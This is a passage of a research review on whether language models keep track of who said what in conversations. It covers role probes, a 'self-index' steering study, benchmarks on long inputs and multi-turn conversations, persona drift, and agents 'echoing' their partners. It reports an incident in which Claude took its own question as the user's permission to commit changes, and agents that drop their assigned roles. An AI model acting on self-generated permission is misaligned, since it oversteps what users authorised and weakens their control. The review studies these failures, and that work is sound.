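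It is uncertain how far this applies in practice. Ye and colleagues ran the position experiment on only one model, and they caution that training on system prompts differs a lot between models. They also inserted the prompt just 100 tokens in, about the length of a paragraph, so the experiment doesn't test what happens at 10,000 or 100,000 tokens. The probes were trained on 1,024-token passages, and nobody has checked whether they still work on much longer texts. Because a probe has to choose one of its roles, the near-perfect Systemness of untagged opening text may also partly reflect the lack of a better option.

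### Predicting which instruction wins

The same probes also partly predicted how gpt-oss-20b would behave when the system message and the user's message contradicted each other. Ye and colleagues recorded the model's states just before it replied to 160 such prompts, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether it would follow the user's instruction. The AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens and 0.60 for those based on the overall size of the states.

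So the role scores carry information about the outcome. The comparison isn't very demanding, though, because neither of those baselines took into account what the instructions asked for, and in some conflicts that favors one side. For example, a model may readily switch to Spanish when a user asks but be much less willing to put every word on its own line.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. For gpt-oss-20b, a classifier given only the two instructions, which one was in the system message and how forcefully each was phrased predicted which one the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of the success rates on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5). A probe on the model's internal states reached 0.93. The AUC of 0.74 for the ratio of Systemness to Userness corresponds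 to a balanced accuracy of only about 0.68, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the ratio may predict no better than a description of the conflict would.

A probe that predicts the winner may be detecting a decision the model has already made rather than roles, and in gpt-oss-20b it worked best on the first token of the reply. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted their probes in three standard ways and got three almost unrelated directions. All three separated the outcomes, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the model itself uses.

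Their behavioural results are more useful here because they show whether the tags had any effect. Compared with a control condition in which both instructions were in the user message, moving one into the system message made gpt-oss-20b follow it 20 percentage points more often and Gemma-4-31B 45 points more often. The gain was 2 points for Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no separate system role and adds system text to the user's turn. Llama-3.1-8B followed an instruction 29 points less often when it was in the system message, so the tags can affect behaviour without having the effect developers want. All of the prompts were single-turn.

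### A mark on the model's own messages

System and user are both outside voices to a model. The confusion that worries users of coding agents is a different one, in which the model takes its own words for the user's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied how models distinguish their own messages from everyone else's. (This is not the group that measured attention in LLaMA2-7B.)

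They wrote 150 dull descriptions, such as a list of entries on a ledger page, with no instructions, no "I" or "you" and no mention of any role. Each was 49 to 65 tokens long. They put every description into an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that the only differences came from the chat template, and compared the model's states in the three versions. Let $D_{AU}$ be the distance between the states in the assistant and user versions, and define $D_{AS}$ and $D_{US}$ in the same way. They then computed

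$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

A small $R_A$ means the user and system versions are close together while the assistant version is farther away. The same ratio can be calculated for the other two roles. Li and colleagues set aside 75 texts for testing, and a layer counts as marking the model's own messages if $R_A$ is lower than both other ratios for at least 60 of them. They call this mark the self-index. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had it in at least one layer beyond the first third of the network.

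They then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?", with the assistant, the user and the system as the options. A model passed if it answered "you" (meaning the assistant) at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. Seven models passed, all of them among the 13 with the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance of this would be

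$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$$

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because several of the models come from the same families and aren't independent cases.

The pass mark was low, as the results after written reasoning show:

| Model | Layers with the mark | "You" for its own messages | "You" for others' messages (higher of the two) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% | yes |
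| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 | 78% | 0% | yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% | yes |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% | yes |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% | no |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 of 60 | 3% | 0% | no |

EXAONE passed even though it attributed most of its own messages to someone else. Length doesn't explain these errors, since the message was about 50 tokens long and came right before the question. If a model misattributes messages at turn 50, its results at turn 1 are therefore needed to tell whether length is the cause.

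The layout contributed to the failures. In the first version, the tested message opened the conversation, which assistant messages rarely do. In a second version, a user first asked for a short description, and the message was the reply. Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and three other models passed this version, and again every model that passed had the mark.

"Own" here means that the template puts the message in the assistant's role. The models hadn't written the descriptions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models directly about a separate question, whether they can tell that someone else wrote a message with an assistant tag. There is some evidence of a further cue for that task, one that depends on neither the tag nor style. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B forms an intention about its answer while reading the user's message, and later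 compares the text of the answer with that intention to judge whether somebody inserted the opening.

### Removing and creating recognition

Li and colleagues went a step further than the role probes by changing the mark and watching what the model did. At each layer they found the eight directions in which a message's states differ most between the assistant version and the user version. They then edited the states with

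$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

where $x$ is the state under edit, $y$ is the state of the same token in the other version, and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions. The edit swaps in eight coordinates from the other version and leaves everything else in the state as it was.

When an assistant message was given the coordinates of a user message, models rarely recognized it as their own. Across six models, one tested both with and without reasoning, the rate of "you" was at most 7% after the edit. In gpt-oss-20b it fell from 77% to about 1%. The reverse edit made models claim messages that carried a user tag. In gpt-oss-20b it raised the rate of "you" for user messages from zero to about 46%, but in GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9% of the gap. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number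 in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits hadn't simply broken them.

A guessing game tested whether the mark affects the model's behavior when nobody asks about authorship. In one message, the writer said they would choose a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user wrote it. Without edits, gpt-oss-20b always got this right. When the mark was removed from the model's own message, the share of games in which it acted as the chooser fell by 53 percentage points under one system prompt and 36 under another. When the mark was added to a user's message, that share rose by 56 and 72 points, respectively.

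This is stronger causal evidence than any available for the role probes. The result also resembles the failure that agent users describe, because a model with an altered mark took a user's message for its own and acted accordingly. But the mark isn't the only source of information, because removing it had no effect on the game in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. The edits never touched the tag that opens the message, so that model may have relied on the tag instead.

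### How well the mark lasts

If the mark weakened along a message, a long message might be recognisably the model's own at the start and not at the end. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the first third of each message with the last third. They took the part $C$ of the squared difference between two versions that different texts have in common, and defined the share kept as

$$\sqrt{C_{\text{last}} / C_{\text{first}}}$$

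In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the model's own message and an outside message kept 0.99 of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 0.50. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the message, such as "hospital" to "school", produced a difference that kept 0.39 of its size.

The last figure roughly matches Xiang's measurements of how a prompt's influence fades. The middle of the last third is five times as far from the start of the message as the middle of the first third, and at Xiang's rates a difference shrinks to between 32% and 41% of its earlier size when the distance grows fivefold. So the trace of an ordinary word faded at the usual rate, the distinction between system and user faded a little more slowly, and the mark on the model's own message didn't fade. Something in the network must keep renewing that mark from token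 to token, but Li and colleagues don't identify what.

Qwen3.8-27B is an unusually strong case. The advantage of the model's own mark over the difference between user and system was 0.49, compared with a median of 0.14 across the seven models that recognised their own messages. The models with neither the mark nor recognition showed no advantage.

The mark in Qwen3.8-27B also depends on formatting. Its template puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages, but not before user or system messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the mark remained at only 9 of 64 layers and the rate of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. gpt-oss-20b was less sensitive, with the rate falling from 77% to 61% when Li and colleagues hid the extra tokens that its template adds. A harness that formats old turns differently from new ones could therefore make a model worse at recognising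 its own words, even in a short conversation.

These experiments did not test long conversations. The messages were so short that the two stretches were only about 40 tokens apart, and the question about the author always came directly after the message. Turns in between wouldn't change the stored mark, but the model would have to find it again. Both gpt-oss and Qwen3.8 read the mark mainly from the tokens that close the message. After forty turns, the model would have to pick the right set of closing tokens from forty nearly identical ones, and nobody has measured whether it does.

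### One model, two results

The two studies seem to contradict each other on gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues found that wording overrides the model's tags. Li and colleagues found that the tags leave a clear mark at 20 of the model's 24 layers, and that the model can use this mark to identify its own messages without ever misattributing anyone else's to itself.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the texts the studies used. The self-index study used a list of ledger entries, which doesn't sound like a user or an assistant, so no other cue competed with the tag. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on web passages that were also neutral, and the probes learned to tell the roles apart. Both studies therefore show that tags leave a readable trace in neutral text. Ye and colleagues then added a competing cue, which was stronger than the tag on the probes' scale.

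The studies also concentrate on different pairs of roles. The poor result for tags in the position experiment concerns system text, and the difference between system and user was also the weaker one in the self-index study. A model can be good at telling its own messages from other people's but poor at telling the developer's from the user's, and this may well be true of gpt-oss-20b.

The position experiment also gave gpt-oss-20b unusual input by placing its standard system prompt at token 100, after other text. Li and colleagues report that its template keeps no system message after a user turn, so the model wouldn't see the prompt there in normal use. Its failure to recognise the prompt in that position may show only that it has learned where system messages belong. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a 20-point gain when an instruction moved into the system message. That gain is a better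 guide to how much the tag matters in its usual place, at least in short prompts.

Neither study covers the case that matters most for agents, an assistant message that sounds like a user. In the incident Dwyer described, Claude asked whether to commit its changes and then treated its own question as permission. An agent's note to itself, such as "now remove the old version", also combines an assistant tag with a user's tone. Ye and colleagues placed user-sounding text in tool tags but not in assistant tags, and Li and colleagues used only text that didn't sound like any particular speaker. In gpt-oss-20b, the tag and the wording would have opposing effects, and it is unknown which would be stronger even in a short conversation, let alone after 50,000 tokens of tool output.

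## Benchmarks: long inputs, long chats and questions about who said what

Benchmarks use far longer texts than the probing experiments, some with hundreds of thousands of tokens. But they score a model's answers, and in most of them the right answer doesn't depend on who wrote each part of the text. So a drop in score on long inputs is evidence about role attribution only if the task requires the model to know who was speaking.

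### The same problem in a longer text

Many tests of long input ask a model to find one fact planted in a lot of irrelevant text. Most current models score above 98% on these tests, according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). *LEAPS* (2026) reports that commercial models came close to the maximum score on simple recall even with 512,000 tokens of input.

A model can find a fact in a long input and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short problems with filler inserted between the evidence and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and a task that gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three of them. In a separate run, the model was asked to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With the problems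 extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums at 30,000 spaces. When they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question stayed side by side, the losses reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model. Finally, they masked the filler, so that attention heads couldn't draw on it at all and only the distance between evidence and question remained:

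| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens take no attention weight, so dilution can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues link them to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards some positions in the text. Dilution could still explain the losses when the spaces came before the evidence, because those spaces took attention weight and didn't change the distance. Distance and dilution may therefore each cause losses on their own.

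Larger models did better. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o still solved every sum but lost 7 points on the mathematics, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Newer models still do worse on long inputs when the work is more complex. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent carries out tasks in an environment whose description the testers can lengthen. Most models, including GPT-5.2, scored above 70% with a description of 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. The models' scores diverged at around 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the leading models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones. The decline mixes several causes, because a longer description also takes more tool calls to explore, and the models lose earlier text when the context overflows.

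None of these tasks depends on who is speaking. The value of a variable is the same whether the user or a tool supplied it. The results matter for roles mainly because they show why tests of role attribution need a control. If a model ignores something the user said 30,000 tokens ago, it may have lost track of who said it, or it may be bad at using any distant text. Telling these apart requires a second task at the same length that doesn't depend on roles.

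### Finding the right turn

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, comes closer to the problem because its long input is a conversation. *TrajLong* (2026) describes the task as reproducing one particular reply from a chat in which the user made several similar requests. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain four times, with other requests in between, and the model might then have to reproduce the third poem. The version OpenAI released in 2025 has two, four or eight similar replies.

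Theory suggests that an attention head that searches by content will make ranking errors when earlier turns look alike. MRCR tests this case, so it should reveal those errors, but recent scores are hard to interpret that way. *LongForge* (2026) reports results at 256,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, after extra training on eight different data sets. The best version scored 32.0 out of 100 with two similar replies, 20.6 with four and 14.8 with eight. Choosing the wrong turn explains only part of these results. A model that picked a candidate at random and copied it perfectly would score at least 50, 25 and 12.5. With two candidates, Qwen scored lower than that, so it must often have failed to reproduce either reply.

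MRCR is also a limited test of whether models track roles, because every candidate is an assistant message. A model could ignore the role tags and still find the third poem, since a poem looks nothing like a request for one. A model that attributed all four poems to the user would lose no marks. *LEAPS* likewise classes MRCR as a test of recall.

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark of memory across many chat sessions, has one category of questions for facts the user stated and another for facts the assistant stated. *ALPBench* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks whose conversations run to nearly a million tokens. If scores fell faster with length for one speaker's facts than for the other's, that would show that the speaker affects what a model can recall.

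A model can correctly answer a question that identifies the speaker even if it mixes speakers up. Suppose an assistant that looks after office laptops once suggested deleting a folder of old reports, and the user never replied. Weeks later the user asks, "Which folder did you want to delete?" The model only has to find the folder's name, because "you" already identifies who made the suggestion. It could still make the dangerous error of treating the suggestion as the user's own request.

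### Speakers who are only names in a transcript

Some benchmarks require a model to tell speakers apart, but the speakers are people in a transcript. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, contains 405 tasks based on material such as group chats, personal notes and activity logs. Ten leading models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. To solve a task, a model had to meet every one of about 13 criteria. When the researchers required only 60% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 passed about 77% of the tasks.

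The researchers sorted the failures on group chats and meeting transcripts into four kinds. The most common was "role confusion", which in this benchmark means misjudging who holds authority or responsibility. In one task, Alice, Brenda and Clara answer questions about recipes and gardening in a shared Slack channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified Alice, who had created the channel and set its working rules, as the senior member of the team, although Clara made the final decisions.

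That error concerns a person's standing in a group, not role tags, so it differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. Crediting a remark to the wrong participant was a separate category, which was also frequent in Gemini 3.1 Pro and in Tencent's Hy3-preview. This is closer to misattribution in a chat, but the model had only the content of the transcript to go by. A model could read role tags perfectly and still misread a group chat, or the reverse, because role tags have a fixed meaning, whereas "Alice" and "Clara" refer to different people in every transcript.

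*CL-bench Life* also reports results by length. Without written reasoning, several models did worse as the inputs grew. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest inputs (above 32,000 tokens), where it solved 23.1% of the tasks. We can learn little from this about long group chats, because the inputs above 32,000 tokens must be mostly activity logs. The longest conversation in the benchmark has 34,900 tokens, while the longest log has 170,800.

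Length did matter in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), where models had to identify a target player from a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds. Every model was less accurate with longer records. The models had to tell players apart by their behaviour, so this result isn't evidence about role tags either.

### Which party the model believes

The UserAssist benchmark gives a model two competing claims that differ mainly in who made them. For example, the user says a chair is green, the assistant says it is yellow, and the user then asks what colour it is. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models on almost 3,000 such conversations, some about the colours of objects and others about the numerical values of letters. The user made the later claim in half of the conversations and the assistant in the other half, so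 a habit of believing the latest claim couldn't by itself produce a bias towards either role.

If $N_{\text{user}}$ is the number of answers that match the user's claim and $N_{\text{assistant}}$ the number that match the assistant's, the bias is

$$\frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 means that it always sides with its own earlier messages. The published shares of answers give these scores:

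| Model | Bias on numbers | Bias on colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +0.63 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after chat training | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | −0.01 | +0.12 |

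Most models with ordinary chat training favoured the user's claims, while models without it and models trained to reason were mostly close to neutral. Pan and colleagues describe the GPT-5 models as having little or no bias, but they base this on averages. GPT-5 itself slightly favoured its own claims about numbers and strongly favoured the user's claims about colours.

To find out where the bias towards believing the user comes from, Pan and colleagues gave two open-weight models extra training. Training on people's preferences between answers increased the bias, and training on worked reasoning reduced it. A few hundred steps of training on UserAssist conversations could strengthen or weaken the bias, and the change carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy.

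A strong preference for one speaker's answer is evidence that a model can tell the speakers apart, though the preference and the ability are not the same thing. With a score of +0.86, GPT-4o gave the user's colour in about 93% of the answers that matched either party. The wording didn't indicate who had written each message, so GPT-4o must have used the tags or the regular alternation of turns to distinguish the user's messages from its own.

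A score near zero, by contrast, doesn't show whether a model can tell speakers apart, because a model that identifies them correctly but ignores that information when answering would also score zero. Pan and colleagues read 100 reasoning traces from each of two models and found mostly this second problem. QwQ-32B looked for the most recent value, regardless of who gave it, in 88 of its traces, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 65. In the published examples, the models name the speakers correctly before choosing an answer.

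UserAssist is therefore good evidence that many models can tell user text from assistant text in a short chat. Its conversations have at most five turns of one-line statements, so it doesn't test whether models can still do this in a long chat.

### Why scores drop when a request arrives in pieces

In a widely discussed study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), models performed worse when users revealed their requests bit by bit. The study split complete instructions into short messages. A problem about making snowballs became five messages, which gave the question, the occasion, the rate of production, the target and the rate of melting. A simulated user, played by another model, revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models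 kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so the new wording doesn't explain the drop.

The number of turns hardly mattered. In a further experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces each, and both models were already much less reliable with two. *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in chats of 5 to 11 turns, found no effect of length in any of 11 models, although only 38 of its 200 chats had more than six turns.

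Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the drop to premature answers. Models guess at missing details, commit to a full solution and keep building on it even when the user adds something that contradicts the guess. In the mathematics and programming tasks, conversations ended with an average score of 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some problems may both encourage early guesses and be hard. Solutions also grew longer as models patched their old attempts, and even correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones from single-message requests.

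Another of their comparisons is more convincing. After a conversation in pieces, the user restated every requirement in one last message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6% over four tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list without the preceding conversation. The requirements were complete and recent in both cases. Something in the earlier exchange must have done the damage, and the model's own answers are the obvious suspect. (Trials that delete the model's past replies from the history test this more directly.)

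Misattribution could be part of the mechanism. Laban and Hayashi suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may then confuse with the user's requirements. In the snowball problem, a model might assume early on that nothing melts and later treat this as part of the question. Laban and Hayashi didn't measure whether this happens. A model might also keep relying on an assumption that it could correctly identify as its own.

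Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the communication between user and model. They consider a guess a sensible response to an incomplete request, but when the guess is wrong and the user adds the next detail without objecting, the model often takes this as confirmation. If they are right, the model credits the user with an approval the user never gave, much as Claude did in the incident Dwyer described.

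Liu and colleagues found that newer models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. On four of the original tasks, GPT-5.2's average fell from 91% with complete instructions to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 94.7% to 60.8% even with written reasoning. The researchers then put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrote the conversation as one complete request and passed only that request on, which raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 81.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that looked up facts from the conversation reached only 56.5%, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

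The case for a mismatch of intent is weaker than these gains suggest. By the last turn of these conversations, the user has normally supplied every detail, and models do well when they get the same details in one message. This counts against Liu and colleagues' argument that users leave out information that no model could recover, however large. The mediator also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier guesses, so the gains fit Laban and Hayashi's explanation just as well.

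One of the mediator's rules was to gather details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses, so it had to sort the conversation by speaker. With the mediator in place, all three models recovered more than half of what they had lost. The mediator also tidied the wording and order of the details, and nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributed. Even so, the result suggests that a model can pick out the user's words in a short conversation when told to. The drop probably comes more from models failing to use that distinction unprompted than from being unable to draw it.

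The 39% figure also depends on how the simulated user behaves. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) compared simulated users that had learned from different collections of chats. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on the same mathematics problems ranged from 9.6% to 26.8% across these users. A real user who notices a wrong assumption and objects might see a much smaller drop.

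### Asking the model who said it

A direct test is to ask the model who the speaker was. Li and colleagues did this in their work on the self-index, but they asked straight after a message of about 50 tokens. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a method from research on human memory. The model works through pairs of words, sometimes receiving the second word and sometimes producing it, and must later judge which words it was given and which it produced. The concern is that a model that can't do this will treat its own mistakes as facts from the user. However, isolated words are much simpler than an agent's history.

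UserAssist could test the effect of length if an experimenter put thousands of tokens of neutral text between the conflicting claims and the final question, then asked which colours the two parties had named and who had named which. If the model still listed both colours but assigned them to the wrong parties more often as the filler grew, it would be remembering what was said but losing track of who said it. GPT-4o's bias towards the user would provide a second measure that doesn't require mentioning the speakers. If that bias faded towards zero while the model still answered with one of the two colours, either its grasp of who had spoken or its preference for the user would have weakened. Asking directly who named which colour could help to show which.

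## Dialogue experiments: instruction drift and taking over the partner's role

Most benchmarks test a single answer at the end of a prepared text. Dialogue experiments instead give each model a role, let the conversation run and check whether the model stays in that role. They provide the best-known evidence that models go wrong in long conversations, including cases where one model starts talking as if it were the other. But a model could fail in most of these ways while still knowing exactly who said what.

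### Two chatbots and a swapped question

Li and colleagues, who measured the attention curves for LLaMA2-7B, also used their paired chatbots to test behaviour. They tested one chatbot, the agent, while its partner played the user. Both chatbots' system prompts came from a set of 100. The agent might have to reply in French, while the partner had to respond to everything with joy. The partner opened with a stock question, and the two then talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

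The researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe question and had the agent answer it. To test the French rule, they asked what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Other rules had their own probes and programs, and all scores ranged from 0 to 1. The probes were never added to the real conversation.

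In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Both models date from 2023, and the result now matters mainly because it started a line of research on instruction drift, the decline in a model's compliance with a standing instruction over a conversation. We can learn little about roles from it, because an agent that was told to answer in French and stops doing so may have misattributed the instruction, forgotten it or disobeyed it.

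In a second measurement, more relevant to roles, Li and colleagues also gave the agent the partner's probe question. For example, they might ask it to describe its most disappointing experience and score the answer for joy. The agent had seen the partner's messages but not the partner's system prompt, yet it gradually began to follow the partner's instruction. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because an agent that had merely lost its instruction would fall back on the model's ordinary behaviour. This agent's shift towards the partner's behaviour is what we would expect if it had begun to confuse the partner's role with its own.

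We would also expect this result from an agent that kept track of who said what. Language models continue patterns, and a run of cheerful messages makes a cheerful reply more likely whoever wrote them. Matching the partner is sometimes appropriate, since an assistant that receives messages in French should usually answer in French. And because the researchers paired the prompts at random, many pairs didn't conflict; an agent could satisfy both prompts by being joyful in French, for example.

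Some of the 100 prompts gave the chatbot facts to remember. These would make a better test, because an agent that presented its partner's facts as its own would be doing more than matching its partner's tone. But the published curve averages over all kinds of prompt and doesn't show these separately.

### Drift in current models

Newer models still drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student had shown 18 symptoms in those turns, for a total between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations where the researchers didn't intervene, the average fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. (The other 1,000 conversations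 tested remedies.)

The score fell fastest at the start. It dropped about 2.4 points every four turns after turn 8, for a total of 12, so the other 8 of the 20 points lost must have gone between turns 4 and 8. Attention dilution would produce a steep early fall, but so would normal changes of topic. A student who has already described being restless in class may move on to the homework, and judges who saw only the latest four messages could miss the earlier description.

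Leins and colleagues didn't measure whether the student began to behave like the friend. But they cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which models still described their persona correctly when asked but showed it less and less in free conversation. This resembles the behavior of the models that could restate a rule while breaking it, and it suggests that the persona was still available to them.

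Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in a model's internal states that separates its default assistant character from other characters. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per topic with Qwen3-32B, each up to 15 turns long. Qwen drifted only slightly from the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, and furthest in those about therapy or philosophy. The role tags are the same whatever the topic, so a weakening grasp of them wouldn't explain this difference. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) offers another explanation, that without a human partner, a model's character moves towards the one training has reinforced most.

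*ContextEcho* (2026) looked for drift in coding sessions, the longest of the settings described here. Its main example ran to 9,643 agent steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Mostly, the models' tone and self-descriptions changed. But the paper tested most of its 23 models on transcripts they hadn't produced, so it doesn't show how all of them would drift in their own sessions. When another model's text appears under the assistant tag, a model that reads the tag correctly has good reason to continue in the same style.

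### How researchers score echoing

The most dramatic role failures come from conversations between two agents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies from a seller agent. The customer had a private budget and wish list, and the seller had private goals. Each agent had tools that the other couldn't see, and only their messages passed between them. The study paired 22 settings for the customer's model with 3 for the seller's, which made 66 configurations, and ran over 2,500 conversations.

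Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and taking on its partner's language, perspective or goals. To detect it, they gave GPT-4o the whole conversation and a description of both agents' roles, and had it judge whether either agent had left its role, and if so, which agent and in which message. They counted echoing only in conversations that ended in a deal, about 93% of the total.

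The results varied widely between models:

| Customer's model | Echoing rate, lowest to highest of the three markets | Average turn of the first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 3 to 4 |

Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't help, and the rates at low, medium and high effort were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Size didn't predict the rate either. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the study, echoed in only 11.5% of its sales conversations.

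The exact percentages depend on the judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but four models judging the same sample found echoing rates from 28.0% (GPT-4o) to 46.2% (GPT-4.1). The ranking of the customer models is probably more reliable than any single rate.

Across all models, the first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that attention to the agent's instructions fades. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the first echo usually came near the end, when the parties were closing the deal. In the published examples, customers echo by confirming the booking or asking whether they can help with anything else, as a seller would at the end of a sale of any length. The early echoes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also fit poorly with a gradual loss of attention. To separate the effect of length from that of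 the deal's stage, an experimenter would have to lengthen the small talk without changing the negotiation.

### Has the agent confused the speakers?

An agent that talks like its partner may have mistaken its partner's messages for its own, or may only have copied them. Some examples look like copying. In one, a customer agent gave its name as John Smith, and the hotel replied that Mr. Smith was all set. The customer then sent back almost the same message, including "Mr. Smith" and a welcome to the hotel.

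Copying can't explain other cases. A purchasing agent running on OpenAI's o3 asked about battery cells, and the seller replied that its catalogue had no details on them. The purchasing agent then wrote a formal sales offer for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, though the seller had made no such offer for it to copy.

Training may explain this case better. Chat models learn from conversations in which a person wants something and the model provides it. In these experiments, the other agent's messages presumably reached the customer agent as user messages, as in an ordinary chat. A model can correctly identify these as user messages and then try to serve the user. This closely fits the published reasoning of one customer agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote that the user wanted it to book a hotel room, although the "user" was the hotel. The model identified the user's messages correctly but mistook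 the user's role in the scenario.

If training is the cause, customers should echo sellers more often than sellers echo customers, because selling resembles a chat model's usual work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found this in all three markets. General confusion about who wrote which message would not obviously explain the difference.

The wording of the task may have contributed to the echoing. The shortest version of the prompt read "You are a customer agent", which could also describe a customer service agent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds or more of conversations when a longer version stated that the agent was booking a room for itself and had no responsibility for the hotel's business.

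The example that looks most like misattribution comes from a fourth setting, in which a patient talked to a doctor. The patient agent, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the doctor that "your home blood sugar readings" suggested poorly controlled diabetes, though the readings were the patient's own. The agent attributed its own facts to its partner, which goes beyond adopting a doctor's tone. But the habit of serving the user could also produce this error, because a model that takes the doctor's role will address its listener as the patient.

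We can't settle this question from the written reasoning, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that it rarely mentioned the agent's own role and often seemed to justify a decision after the fact.

### The same words with different labels

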